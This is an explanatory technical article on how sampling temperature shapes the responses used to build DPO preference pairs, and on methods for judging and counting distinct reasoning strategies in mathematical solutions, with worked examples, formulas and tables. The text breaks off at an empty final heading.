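# Sampling diversity and distinct reasoning paths in preference pairs for language models

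## How preference pairs are made from sampled answers

A preference pair is a training example made up of a prompt and two responses, with the better response labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Developers use these pairs late in training, once a language model can already follow instructions, to shift it towards better answers. Both responses often come from the model itself. The developer samples several answers to one prompt, scores each, and pairs a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one. A training method called direct preference optimization (DPO) then adjusts the model so that the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

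The answers differ because the model generates text by random draws. A setting called temperature controls how far those draws stray from the most likely text. A reasoning path is the written chain of steps from problem to answer in one response, and its strategy is the main idea behind the solution. Two solutions to a mathematics problem may use different strategies, or they may share a strategy and show only surface variation, meaning differences in wording, notation, layout or level of detail. Twenty sampled reasoning paths can therefore contain anywhere from one to twenty strategies.

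### One problem, four answers

Suppose a model answers the same algebra problem four times: given x + y = 10 and xy = 21, find x² + y².

- **Strategy A** uses an identity: x² + y² = (x + y)² − 2xy = 100 − 42 = 58.
- **Reworded A** runs: "Squaring the sum gives x² + 2xy + y² = 100. The middle term is 42, which leaves 58."
- **Strategy B** finds the numbers themselves, 3 and 7, and adds 9 + 49 = 58.
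- **Wrong A** starts from the same identity, forgets the factor 2, and gets 100 − 21 = 79.

An answer key can only distinguish the answer 58 from the answer 79. The first three responses therefore get the same mark, even though two of them are nearly the same solution and the third is a different one.

### How sampling produces different answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

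$$p_T(i) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

The sampling program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until it draws an end marker. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The term policy, from reinforcement learning, refers to the model viewed as a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. It is written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters.

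Temperature changes the gaps between the tokens' probabilities but not their order. The odds of token $i$ against token $j$ are $\exp((z_i - z_j)/T)$, so lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the odds, and raising it from 1 to 2 takes their square root. As the temperature approaches zero, almost all the probability goes to the most likely token, and sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always picks that token. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) uses a toy vocabulary of four tokens with logits 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The middle columns below show their probabilities.

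| Temperature | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Tokens kept at top-p 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 2 |
| 1.0 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 4 |

The last column adds a second setting, top-p. The program sorts the tokens from most to least probable and keeps the shortest list from the top whose total probability reaches $p$. It discards the rest, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and draws a token from them. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced this method as nucleus sampling, to cut off the long tail of very unlikely tokens. As *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) explains, samplers usually apply top-p after temperature, so a higher temperature flattens the distribution and lets more tokens past the same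 cut-off. In the toy case, top-p 0.95 excludes two tokens at temperature 0.5 and none at temperature 2.

Makers of reasoning models usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1. According to Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, they do so because low temperatures can trap a model in repetitive loops, while higher ones encourage it to explore alternative reasoning paths. But the temperature formula acts on each token separately, not on whole reasoning paths. In the sum-and-product problem, a few draws decide between the identity and the search for two numbers, and many others decide between "so" and "therefore", or between a formula and a sentence. Raising the temperature makes all of these choices more random. The number of possible texts also doesn't show how many reasoning paths there are. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that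 a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of twenty tokens, but the sum-and-product problem has only a handful of sensible solutions.

### Where the idea of diverse reasoning paths comes from

Much of the confidence that sampling produces different ways of reasoning comes from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a method for answering questions that involves no training. People can reach the same correct answer by several lines of thought, and the method simulates this by sampling 40 responses per question, at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7, and taking the most common final answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. Voting worked less well on responses from beam search, which keeps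 several high-probability continuations and produces less varied text.

The gain was large, but it is weak evidence that the sampled paths used different strategies. The vote counts only final answers, so it succeeds whenever correct answers agree and wrong ones scatter. Forty attempts at the same strategy, each with its own chance of a mistake, would meet that condition. One of the paper's examples shows how similar two "paths" can be. Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question asks for the distance between the stops. One sampled path computes 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. The other computes 60 − 15 = 45 and then 45 − 20 = 25. The second path also works out how far into the trip the second stop is, but both paths subtract the same two numbers from 60, in a different order.

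Voting over sampled answers improves accuracy less for later models. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, found that extra samples added 0.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents. They added 1.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the MATH-500 mathematics problems, 98% of which it already solved in one attempt. Loo attributes these small gains to near-identical reasoning paths. The study was small and measured accuracy and cost but not the similarity of the paths, so this is only a plausible interpretation of a ceiling effect.

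In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) found that repeated samples from a model agree more when it reasons before answering, even when the answers are wrong. Althoubi compared Alibaba's Qwen3 models with themselves, since they can run with or without a written reasoning stage on the same weights. On MATH-500, two wrong answers to the same problem from the 8-billion-parameter model matched with probability 0.509 when reasoning was on and 0.379 when it was off. The direction was the same in all ten comparisons across five benchmarks and two model sizes. It also held in all nine comparisons that could be repeated on problems where both modes made at least two errors, which rules out the explanation that the reasoning mode fails on a different set of problems. These results cover only final answers and don't show whether the reasoning paths are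 also more alike.

### Scoring the samples and forming the pairs

A recipe from 2026 shows the pipeline in current use. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, describe two openly documented Japanese language models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 32 billion. They first trained each model on example responses, a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Then they built the preference data in four steps:

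1. For each prompt, they sampled four responses from the fine-tuned model at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.95.
2. A second model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, acted as an LLM judge, a language model that grades responses. It gave each response a helpfulness score from 1 to 10. Safety prompts had a separate scale from 1 to 5.
3. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. Where scores tied, a random draw picked one chosen response and up to two rejected ones.
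4. Filters removed weak contrasts. A helpfulness pair stayed only if its best score was above 6 and the gap was at least 2. The team also dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

The result was 154,561 pairs for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger.

No step compares the strategies of the four responses. The judge grades each response separately on usefulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and specificity. Its instructions are to base the score mainly on the final answer, to check the reasoning only for errors, contradictions and invented claims, and to deduct points for repetition. In the algebra problem, the judge might give 9 to each of the three correct responses and 3 to the incorrect one, which uses strategy A. The incorrect response becomes the rejected one, and the chosen one is picked at random from the other three. Two of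 those use strategy A and one uses B, so there is only a one-in-three chance that the pair contains two different strategies. If all four responses had been correct with equal scores, the gap filter would have left no pair, however different the solutions were.

Other recent recipes follow the same pattern with different numbers. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes models that learn to report how fine-tuning has shifted their own alignment. The study sampled five reports per prompt at temperature 1.0 and paired the best with the worst if their scores were far enough apart. *Q-Reflector* (2026) describes a model that checks whether an action on a computer screen had its intended effect. The recipe samples five responses at temperature 0.8 and pairs a correct verdict with a wrong one, which yielded 559 pairs from 880 training cases.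 The paper also cautions that a correct verdict does not guarantee a correct explanation, which applies to every recipe of this kind.

*Macro* (2026) samples up to ten candidates at temperature 1.1 for the task of editing a text so that a model's classification of it flips. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.5 gave steadily more distinct candidates but changed the share of successful flips by at most a few percentage points, in no consistent direction. Distinct edits don't necessarily reflect distinct ways of reasoning, and text classification is very different from algebra.

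The responses need not come from the policy. *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model, was trained on pairs that matched completions from a stronger model, Qwen3 32B, with deliberately poorer responses. Its developers had found that further imitation of the stronger model's reasoning made their own model worse. The contrast in each pair comes from a difference in ability that the developers arranged, whereas LLM-jp-4 relies on chance differences among four sampled answers.

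### What DPO does with a pair

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO as a shorter alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback. The older procedure first trains a separate reward model on people's choices between responses, then uses reinforcement learning to make the language model being trained, called the policy, score well on it. It commonly assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. DPO keeps this assumption but drops the separate reward model. It measures a response's reward by how much more likely the response has become under the policy than under a frozen reference model, usually the fine-tuned model as it stood before DPO began.

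For a response $y$, let $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. Its reward is $\beta \log \rho(y)$, where β is a positive number that the developer sets. Write $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one. The loss, which training makes as small as possible, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma(m)\right], \qquad m = \beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l).$$

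Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in the data, and $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The reward margin $m$ is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one.

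A smaller β lets the policy drift further from the reference. Suppose training makes the chosen response $e$ (about 2.7) times likelier than it was and the rejected one $e$ times less likely. The two logarithms are then 1 and −1. With β = 0.5, the margin is 1 and the loss is about 0.31. With β = 0.1, the margin is only 0.2 and the loss is about 0.60, and the logarithms would have to be 10 apart instead of 2 to reach a margin of 1. Liu and colleagues used 0.5. The introspection study used 0.1, and so did the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model trained on more than 100,000 pairs, some of them made from sampled responses scored by a reward model.

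In the LLM-jp-4 recipe, Liu and colleagues summed the log-probabilities over the entire response, which includes the reasoning as well as the final answer. The judge's score reflects mostly the answer, but training raises or lowers the probability of every step that led to it. If chance makes B the chosen response, the search for two numbers becomes more likely relative to the identity, even though the judge never compared the two methods.

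### Which two answers make a useful pair

The four responses to the algebra problem form six possible pairs, which carry different information. Strategy A and wrong A give the clearest contrast because they start the same way and diverge at the factor of 2, so the label isolates the mistake. Strategy B against wrong A has the same label, but the responses differ in almost every line. The pair doesn't show whether B won because its arithmetic was right or because finding the numbers is a better method than using the identity, even though using the identity is sound.

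Pairing strategy A with a reworded version of itself teaches the model almost nothing about algebra, because any difference in score would have to come from style. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue more generally, in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, that DPO lacks a learning signal when chosen and rejected responses come from nearly the same distribution. Pairing strategy A with strategy B gives two correct solutions, which an answer key cannot rank. A developer who labels one as better trains the model to prefer that method. That may be reasonable, since the search for whole numbers fails when the values are not whole, but it does not teach the model to avoid errors.

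This raises two separate questions. The first is whether several samples from one model differ in strategy or mostly on the surface. The second is whether a preference pair needs two strategies to be useful, or whether a model learns more from it when both responses share one. The example was written to include a strategy B, but a real model may never produce it, even if sampled forty times.

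## Deciding when two solutions use different strategies, and counting them

Counting the strategies in a set of samples requires a rule for when two solutions share one. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, proposed such a rule for mathematics. They use the word "approach" for a strategy, and they treat two correct solutions as different approaches if they differ meaningfully in at least one of these respects:

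- the mathematical tools, such as algebra or geometry
- the structural set-up, such as defining an auxiliary function or substituting directly
- the viewpoint, such as working with coordinates or reasoning about the figure itself

Two solutions that differ only on the surface use the same strategy. In the sum-and-product problem, strategies A and B differ in set-up, because B solves for x and y and A never finds them. The two solutions to the bike-trip problem use the same strategy.

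*FlowBalance* (Huang, Panaganti and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a change in viewpoint on a problem from a competition set. One model used the Cayley–Menger determinant, a formula for a tetrahedron's volume in terms of its edge lengths. Another used the fact that the tetrahedron fits inside a 4 × 5 × 8 box, which makes the problem much easier to picture.

The word "meaningfully" leaves room for judgment, and the three respects suit mathematics better than other subjects. Lee and colleagues expect tasks such as writing programs or open-ended planning to need their own definitions.

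### How often people agree

Lee and colleagues tested whether people could apply the rule consistently. They took 20 problems from the training set of MATH, a collection of competition problems, and formed four pairs of model-written solutions for each. They kept only solutions whose reasoning and answer were both correct. By their own labels, which the annotators didn't see, half the pairs shared a strategy. The 17 annotators were graduate students with at least a bachelor's degree in an engineering-related field. Two annotators judged each pair independently, and they agreed on 64 of the 80 pairs, or 80%.

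Two people guessing at random on such a balanced set would agree about half the time, so 80% agreement is 60% of the way from guessing to perfect agreement. Annotators agreed on 91% of the pairs in intermediate algebra but on only 67% in geometry and 67% in counting and probability, which is a third of the way from guessing to perfect agreement. The percentages imply small samples of about 44 algebra pairs and 36 pairs from the other two subjects together. The researchers also kept only problems for which they could find two pairs of each kind, so people might agree less often on unselected solutions.

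Annotators' disagreement means that many sets of solutions have no single correct number of strategies, especially in geometry. Averaging over many problems cancels out random differences between annotators, but not one annotator's habit of lumping solutions together or splitting them apart. Two counts are therefore comparable only if the same person or model made both.

### Letting a language model group the solutions

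People can't label the thousands of solutions that a study of sampling produces, so Lee and colleagues gave the work to an LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2. For each problem, the procedure has four steps:

1. The researchers split the correct solutions into chunks of at most eight.
2. The judge sorts each chunk into groups. It gives each group a short name and describes its main idea in a sentence or two.
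3. The researchers take one representative solution from each group, and the judge sorts all the representatives in a single pass.
4. Each solution joins the final group of its representative.

In early trials, the judge separated solutions that differed only in notation, formatting or an extra check at the end. The final prompt therefore tells it to merge solutions whenever a distinction is ambiguous. If one sentence could explain why two solutions work, they usually belong together. The prompt also lists differences to ignore, such as variable names and the order of steps, and asks the judge to reconsider every pair of groups before it answers. Chunking also lowers the counts, because the last pass can merge groups that the judge wrongly split within a chunk but can't separate solutions that the judge wrongly merged there.

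In one published example, the problem is to find the length of an angle bisector in a triangle with sides 9, 12 and 15. All six solutions use the angle bisector theorem to divide the side of length 9 into parts of 5 and 4. Four then apply a standard formula for the bisector's length, one applies Stewart's theorem, and one uses the law of cosines. Lee and colleagues present the judge's grouping of these solutions as correct. But the standard formula follows from Stewart's theorem, so a mathematician could reasonably group those five solutions together. Two of the six solutions place the triangle's right angle at the wrong corner. Nothing later in either solution depends on this mistake, and both count as correct because the researchers check only final answers at this stage.

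The judge agreed with the human labels on 85% of the 80 pairs. It differed on only two of the 64 pairs that the annotators had agreed on, but on ten of the 16 disputed pairs, where the researchers had settled the label themselves. A second judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, also scored 85%, with seven errors on the agreed pairs and five on the disputed ones. For Qwen2.5-3B before any further training, GPT-5.2 found an average of 2.30 strategies among 16 correct solutions, and Claude found 2.13. The study's main conclusions held with either judge, but a difference of 0.2 between two published counts could come from the choice of judge alone.

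Using this method to group up to 64 solutions for each of 150 problems cost about $7, or roughly 5 cents a problem. Automatic scores that compare texts or embeddings cost even less, but they can make a reworded solution look like a new strategy.

### Solution modes that a program can check

Another way to avoid disputes is to choose tasks in which a program can tell solutions apart. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) built such a benchmark, ModeBench, to study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a program or answer key scores each sampled response. The program that checks a ModeBench response also assigns it to a solution mode, a class of correct solutions that count as the same. This assignment is the same every time, needs no judge, and doesn't depend on wording.

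ModeBench has five kinds of task, each at five difficulty levels. The last column gives the average number of known modes per test problem at the easiest level.

| Task | What the model writes | Two responses share a mode if they have | Modes separate | Known modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | An arithmetic expression that reaches a target | The same structure, ignoring swaps such as 3 + 6 and 6 + 3 | Routes | 4.5 |
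| MathIR | A sequence of operations that solves an equation | The same intermediate equations | Routes | 5.0 |
| Graph coloring | Colors for the blank points of a network | The same colors | Answers | 6.3 |
| PantryPlan | A choice of ingredients within dietary limits | The same ingredients | Answers | 18.2 |
| Python factors | A one-line function that returns a factor of each input | The same outputs on the test inputs | Answers | 229.4 |

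In one MathIR problem, a model can solve x/2 − 9 = −1 by two routes. It can add 9 to both sides to get x/2 = 8, then double both sides. Or it can double both sides first to get x − 18 = −2, then add 18 to both sides. Both routes end at x = 16, and the program counts them as two modes.

In graph coloring, each valid coloring is a separate mode, regardless of how the model found it. A model could find two colorings by the same trial-and-error method, or reach one coloring by two different arguments. The program can't distinguish these cases because the prompt asks only for the colors. In the Python task, two functions that work in different ways share a mode if their outputs match. A high count in these three tasks therefore shows that a model's answers vary, but not necessarily its reasoning. Countdown and MathIR come closer to measuring strategies, but d'Aliberti and colleagues note that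 even there a mode describes what the response does, not the reasoning behind it.

Two solutions can also take different routes while using the same strategy. In Countdown, (3 + 6) + 9 and 3 + (6 + 9) count as different modes, although few people would call them different strategies. In the Python task, always returning the smaller factor of a pair and always returning the larger one are different modes too.

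D'Aliberti and colleagues tested how much such choices matter by repeating part of their analysis with coarser definitions. At the second difficulty level of the Python task, a training method that rehearses stored solutions had produced 0.43 more modes per eight responses than ordinary training. When the two factors of a pair counted as one mode, the gain fell to 0.08. At the third level, it fell from 0.42 to zero. With a differently worded prompt, however, gains of 0.56 and 0.50 remained under the coarser definition. Researchers still have to choose a definition, even though the checking program removes disagreement about how to apply it.

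### From groups to numbers

Once each correct solution has a group, several formulas can summarize the grouping. They apply equally to strategies and program-defined modes. Let $P$ be the probability that a sampled response is correct, and let $q_c$ be the share of correct responses that use strategy $c$, so the shares add up to 1.

Lee and colleagues use strategy coverage, written cov@N, which is the expected number of distinct strategies among N correct samples. The probability that all N samples miss strategy $c$ is $(1-q_c)^N$, so

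$$\text{cov@}N = \sum_c \left[1-(1-q_c)^N\right].$$

D'Aliberti and colleagues also report distinct@K, the expected number of distinct correct modes among K samples, whether or not all K are correct:

$$\text{distinct@}K = \sum_c \left[1-(1-Pq_c)^K\right].$$

Their main measure is pairwise correct-mode diversity (PCMD), the probability that two correct samples belong to different modes. The probability that both belong to mode $c$ is $q_c^2$, which gives

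$$\text{PCMD} = 1-\sum_c q_c^2, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{1-\text{PCMD}}.$$

The second formula converts PCMD into an effective number of solutions, which is the number of equally common modes that would give the same PCMD. Ecologists use the same index to measure species diversity.

Suppose 90% of a model's correct solutions use strategy A and 10% use strategy B. Then PCMD is 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18, so two correct solutions drawn at random have an 18% chance of using different strategies. The effective number is 1/0.82, or about 1.22. Coverage grows with the number of correct samples, from 1.18 for two to 1.57 for eight and 1.81 for sixteen. For two samples it always equals 1 + PCMD, because a pair contains at least one strategy and has a probability of PCMD of containing a second.

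Coverage is more sensitive than PCMD to the number of rare strategies a model has. If ten strategies with a share of 1% each replace strategy B, PCMD rises only from 0.18 to 0.19, but cov@16 rises from 1.81 to 2.49, since sixteen draws have a fair chance of finding one or two of the rare ones. PCMD describes a typical pair, so coverage is more useful to a developer who plans to sample many responses and keep the unusual ones.

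Of these measures, only distinct@K depends on accuracy. The table shows five imaginary models, each answering a problem eight times. It includes pass@8, the probability that at least one of the eight responses is correct, which is $1-(1-P)^8$.

| Accuracy per response | Split between A and B | pass@8 | distinct@8 | PCMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 90/10 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 90/10 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 0.18 |
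| 100% | 90/10 | 1.00 | 1.57 | 0.18 |
| 25% | 70/30 | 0.90 | 1.25 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 95/5 | 1.00 | 1.34 | 0.10 |

The balance between strategies is the same in the top three rows, but distinct@8 rises by half because the model gives fewer wrong answers. The bottom two rows could be one model before and after training. Its distinct@8 rises even though it uses strategy B far less often after training, so someone who looked only at distinct@8 would conclude that training had made the model more varied.

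In practice, researchers have to estimate these quantities from a limited number of samples. If $n_c$ of $M$ correct solutions fall in group $c$, the estimates are

$$\widehat{\text{cov}}\text{@}N = \sum_c\left[1-\frac{\binom{M-n_c}{N}}{\binom{M}{N}}\right], \qquad \widehat{\text{PCMD}} = 1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{M(M-1)}.$$

The fraction in the coverage formula is the chance that none of the N solutions picked from the M belong to group $c$. If the six triangle solutions form groups of four, one and one, the estimated PCMD is 1 − 12/30 = 0.6. Three solutions picked from the six then contain two strategies on average.

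Both estimates need a minimum number of correct answers per problem. PCMD is undefined for a problem with fewer than two, and d'Aliberti and colleagues normally average each model over the problems where it has at least two, so two models' averages can cover different problems. Lee and colleagues estimate cov@16 from up to 64 solutions per problem. They keep only problems on which every version of their smaller model, trained or untrained, gave at least 16 correct solutions. This makes the comparison fairer but leaves out the hardest problems.

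Researchers can also apply the PCMD formula to strategies that an LLM judge has identified. Huang and colleagues did this for correct answers to the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Their training method scored 0.219, compared with 0.102 for GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. These scores correspond to effective numbers of only 1.28 and 1.11 strategies. The comparison used a single training run of each method, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

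### Problems that allow only one strategy

A low count says little about a model if the problem has only one sensible solution. Lee and colleagues therefore screened problems before measuring anything:

1. Qwen3-4B, a small model, attempted each problem 16 times. The researchers dropped problems that it solved less than 20% of the time, and problems whose solutions averaged under 300 tokens.
2. GPT-5.2 proposed four different plans for solving each remaining problem.
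3. Qwen3-4B tried each plan eight times. A plan survived if at least one attempt reached the correct answer.
4. GPT-5.2 checked that the surviving plans were really different. A problem passed if at least three were.

The share of problems that passed the screening rose with difficulty, from 0.7% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K (9 of 1,319) to 32.9% of the 7,500 MATH training problems and 48.6% of the 675 problems in OlympiadBench, a harder competition set. Screening the MATH problems cost about $110.

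Hardly any GSM8K problems pass this screen, which is more reason to doubt that Wang and colleagues' gain from voting on GSM8K depended on different strategies.

These shares are not the true proportions of problems with several solutions, because a problem with exactly two strategies fails and the length rule alone may remove many short word problems. The final check treats a problem as having one approach if its solution follows directly from a basic identity or a single standard equation. The sum-and-product problem would probably fail for that reason, despite its two strategies. On 50 problems with human labels, the check had a precision of 96% and a recall of 87%, so it missed some problems that people would have passed.

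The result also depends on which model tries the plans. When Lee and colleagues replaced Qwen3-4B with a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, 30 problems passed only with the stronger model. Those problems had several strategies, but the smaller model couldn't carry them out. A developer who wants varied solutions from a particular model would need to run the screen with that model.

### Grouping wrong solutions

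Lee and colleagues group only correct solutions, and PCMD excludes wrong ones by definition. This is a serious gap for preference pairs because the rejected response is often wrong. A developer has to identify the strategy behind a failed attempt to know whether the pair contrasts two strategies or good and bad uses of the same one.

*Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) groups responses by the strategy each one attempted, whether or not the response is correct. It uses the groups in a training method that rewards sets of responses for being both accurate and varied. The judge looks at the overall plan and the technique used for each key step, and ignores the final answer. Two responses belong in the same group only if both the plan and the techniques match, and an arithmetic slip doesn't create a new group.

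The prompt illustrates this with seven responses to a problem that asks for the smallest solution of |5x − 1| = |3x + 2|, which is −1/8. Three responses consider two cases, one where the expressions inside the absolute values are equal and one where they are negatives of each other. These three form one group, even though one contains a slip and gives the answer 0. A response that divides the number line into intervals forms a second group, and one that squares both sides forms a third. The last two, a guess and a mixture of nonsense and computer code, go into a separate group numbered 100. Orney and colleagues exclude that group when they count strategies, since a model could otherwise earn credit for variety by producing gibberish.

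By this rule, wrong A in the sum-and-product problem belongs with strategy A, so the four responses contain two strategies.

Orney and colleagues' judge draws finer distinctions than Lee and colleagues' prompt. It separates solutions that remove an absolute value in different ways, which Lee and colleagues' prompt might merge as versions of the same algebra. Counts from the two studies are therefore not comparable. The instruction to put code in group 100 also discards a possibly legitimate strategy, such as searching for the answer with a program.

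The 85% agreement with human labels was measured only on correct solutions, so there is less reason to trust a judge on wrong ones. Correct solutions tend to follow one plan to the end, but a failed attempt may begin with one method and drift into another. Since responses must match at every key step to share a group, such an attempt can end up in a group of its own. A batch of these attempts can then look more varied than a batch of correct solutions.

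## Cheap diversity scores and where they fail

A judge that groups solutions by strategy costs about 5 cents a problem, which adds up in a training run that scores new samples at every step. Many researchers therefore use a formula that scores the diversity of a set of responses without identifying any strategies. Five such measures are common in work on mathematical reasoning: bigram distance, Self-BLEU, embedding distance, the share of distinct equations, and Reasoning Path Divergence (RPD). Lee and colleagues compared all five with their judge's groupings.

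### Word overlap

A bigram is a pair of neighboring tokens. If $G(s)$ is the collection of bigrams in response $s$, repeats included, the bigram distance between two responses is

$$d(s_A, s_B) = 1-\frac{|G(s_A)\cap G(s_B)|}{|G(s_A)\cup G(s_B)|}.$$

It is 0 when the two collections match and 1 when they have nothing in common. The table shows it for short versions of the sum-and-product solutions, split at spaces, with punctuation ignored.

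| Response | Text | Bigrams shared with A | Distance from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | We know x + y = 10 and xy = 21. So x² + y² = 100 − 42 = 58. | 20 | 0 |
| B | We know x + y = 10 and xy = 21. So x² + y² = 3² + 7² = 58. | 16 | 0.33 |
| Reworded A | Squaring the sum gives x² + 2xy + y² = 100. The middle term is 42, which leaves 58. | 4 | 0.88 |
| Reworded B | The numbers are 3 and 7, so the squares add up to 9 + 49 = 58. | 1 | 0.97 |

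A and B have 20 bigrams each and share 16, so their distance is 1 − 16/24, or about 0.33. Reworded A has 18 bigrams and shares only 4 with A, so its distance from A is 1 − 4/34, or about 0.88. The reworded copy therefore scores more than twice as far from A as B does, even though B uses a different strategy. Rewording B as well corrects the order, but only because the new sentence shares almost no words with A.

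Self-BLEU also measures overlap, but across a whole set of responses. It comes from *Texygen* (2018), a platform for testing text generators, and builds on BLEU, a score for machine translation. BLEU measures how many of a text's short word sequences also occur in one or more reference texts. As *Exploring More, Reasoning Better* (2026) explains, BLEU counts a repeated phrase at most as many times as it appears in any single reference, and lowers the score if the text is shorter than the references. Self-BLEU scores each response with all the others as references, then averages the results. High values mean similar texts, so researchers usually report 1 − Self-BLEU as the diversity score.

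Self-BLEU depends heavily on the length of the word sequences it compares. In the *Texygen* results, one model scored 0.95 with sequences of two words and 0.49 with sequences of five, so published values are comparable only if the settings match. Self-BLEU can also miss variety completely. If a set contains A twice and B twice, word for word, every response has a perfect match among its references, and the diversity score is 0 even though the set contains two strategies.

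*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) found that the ratio by which a compression program shrinks a collection of texts captures much the same information as slower overlap scores. This ratio shares their weakness of detecting only repeated wording.

### Embeddings, entropy and equations

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The embedding distance between two solutions is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Replacing "so" with "therefore" in one solution should barely change this distance. But all solutions to the same problem share a subject, and that subject largely determines their vectors.

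Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Path Divergence*, measured 8,986 pairs of solutions to 100 mathematics problems and found that most embedding distances lay between 0 and 0.04. Within this narrow range, the distances can rank pairs wrongly. One problem asked for the constant term of a long polynomial expression. One solution expanded everything, while the other multiplied only the constant terms. The distance between them was 0.015, at the 44th percentile, so more than half of all pairs were scored as more different than these two.

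Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens or whole responses, so it requires no comparison of texts. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, object that entropy rises just as readily when a model produces more kinds of wrong answer. They propose a version that counts only correct responses, but note that measuring the diversity of strategies still requires a separate test. Their version also rises when a model words the same correct solution in different ways.

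Comparing equations, which seem closer to the mathematics than words do, can lead to the same mistake as bigram distance. *Progress or Regress?* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2024) studied models that train repeatedly on their own answers, and its measures of diversity included the share of distinct equations. A program extracts every equation from a set of solutions and divides the number of different equations by the total. In the table, A and B contain six equations between them, counting a chain such as x² + y² = 100 − 42 = 58 as one. Four are different, so the score is 0.67. A and reworded A contain four equations, all different, and score 1. This pair scores higher because one solution restates the given equations and the other doesn't.

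Yuan, Yuan and colleagues used equations to remove duplicates even earlier, in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023). They sampled 100 responses to each GSM8K training question and kept one correct response for every distinct list of equations. This reduced the average number of correct responses per question from 53.3 to 5.25 for a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, and from 88.7 to 2.78 for one with 33 billion. These counts still overstate the variety of strategies, because the rule treats 3 + 4 = 7 and 4 + 3 = 7 as different and would keep both solutions to the bike-trip problem. Yuan and colleagues kept such reordered solutions on purpose, to teach the model that the order of these steps doesn't matter.

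### Comparing summaries of the steps

RPD tries to remove the wording before it measures anything. Ju and colleagues compute it in three stages:

1. A language model, Qwen3-14B, reduces each solution to a list of three to five steps. The prompt asks for a description of the method without its numbers, such as "combine the individual rates" instead of "calculate 1/3 + 1/6".
2. An embedding model turns each step into a vector.
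3. For every step in the shorter list, a program finds the closest step in the longer list. RPD is the average of these smallest distances.

If the shorter list has steps $a_1,\dots,a_m$, the longer one has steps $b_1,\dots,b_n$, and $e(\cdot)$ is the embedding, then

$$\text{RPD} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\min_{j}\left[1-\cos\big(e(a_i),e(b_j)\big)\right].$$

If the three steps of a short solution have nearest distances of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.05, the RPD is 0.25. The order of the steps has no effect, and a longer restatement of the same solution scores low because each step of the short solution is close to a step in the longer one. The polynomial pair had an RPD of 0.259, at the 87th percentile.

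The matching can also miss new steps in the longer list, because a step there enters the sum only if it is the closest match for a step in the shorter list. If a five-step solution contains all three steps of a shorter one plus a new idea, the distance can be close to zero. A single new step in the shorter list does count, but the average dilutes it. *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter* (2026) still used RPD, with the same embedding model, to measure diversity between reasoning paths.

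### Shared text and paraphrase

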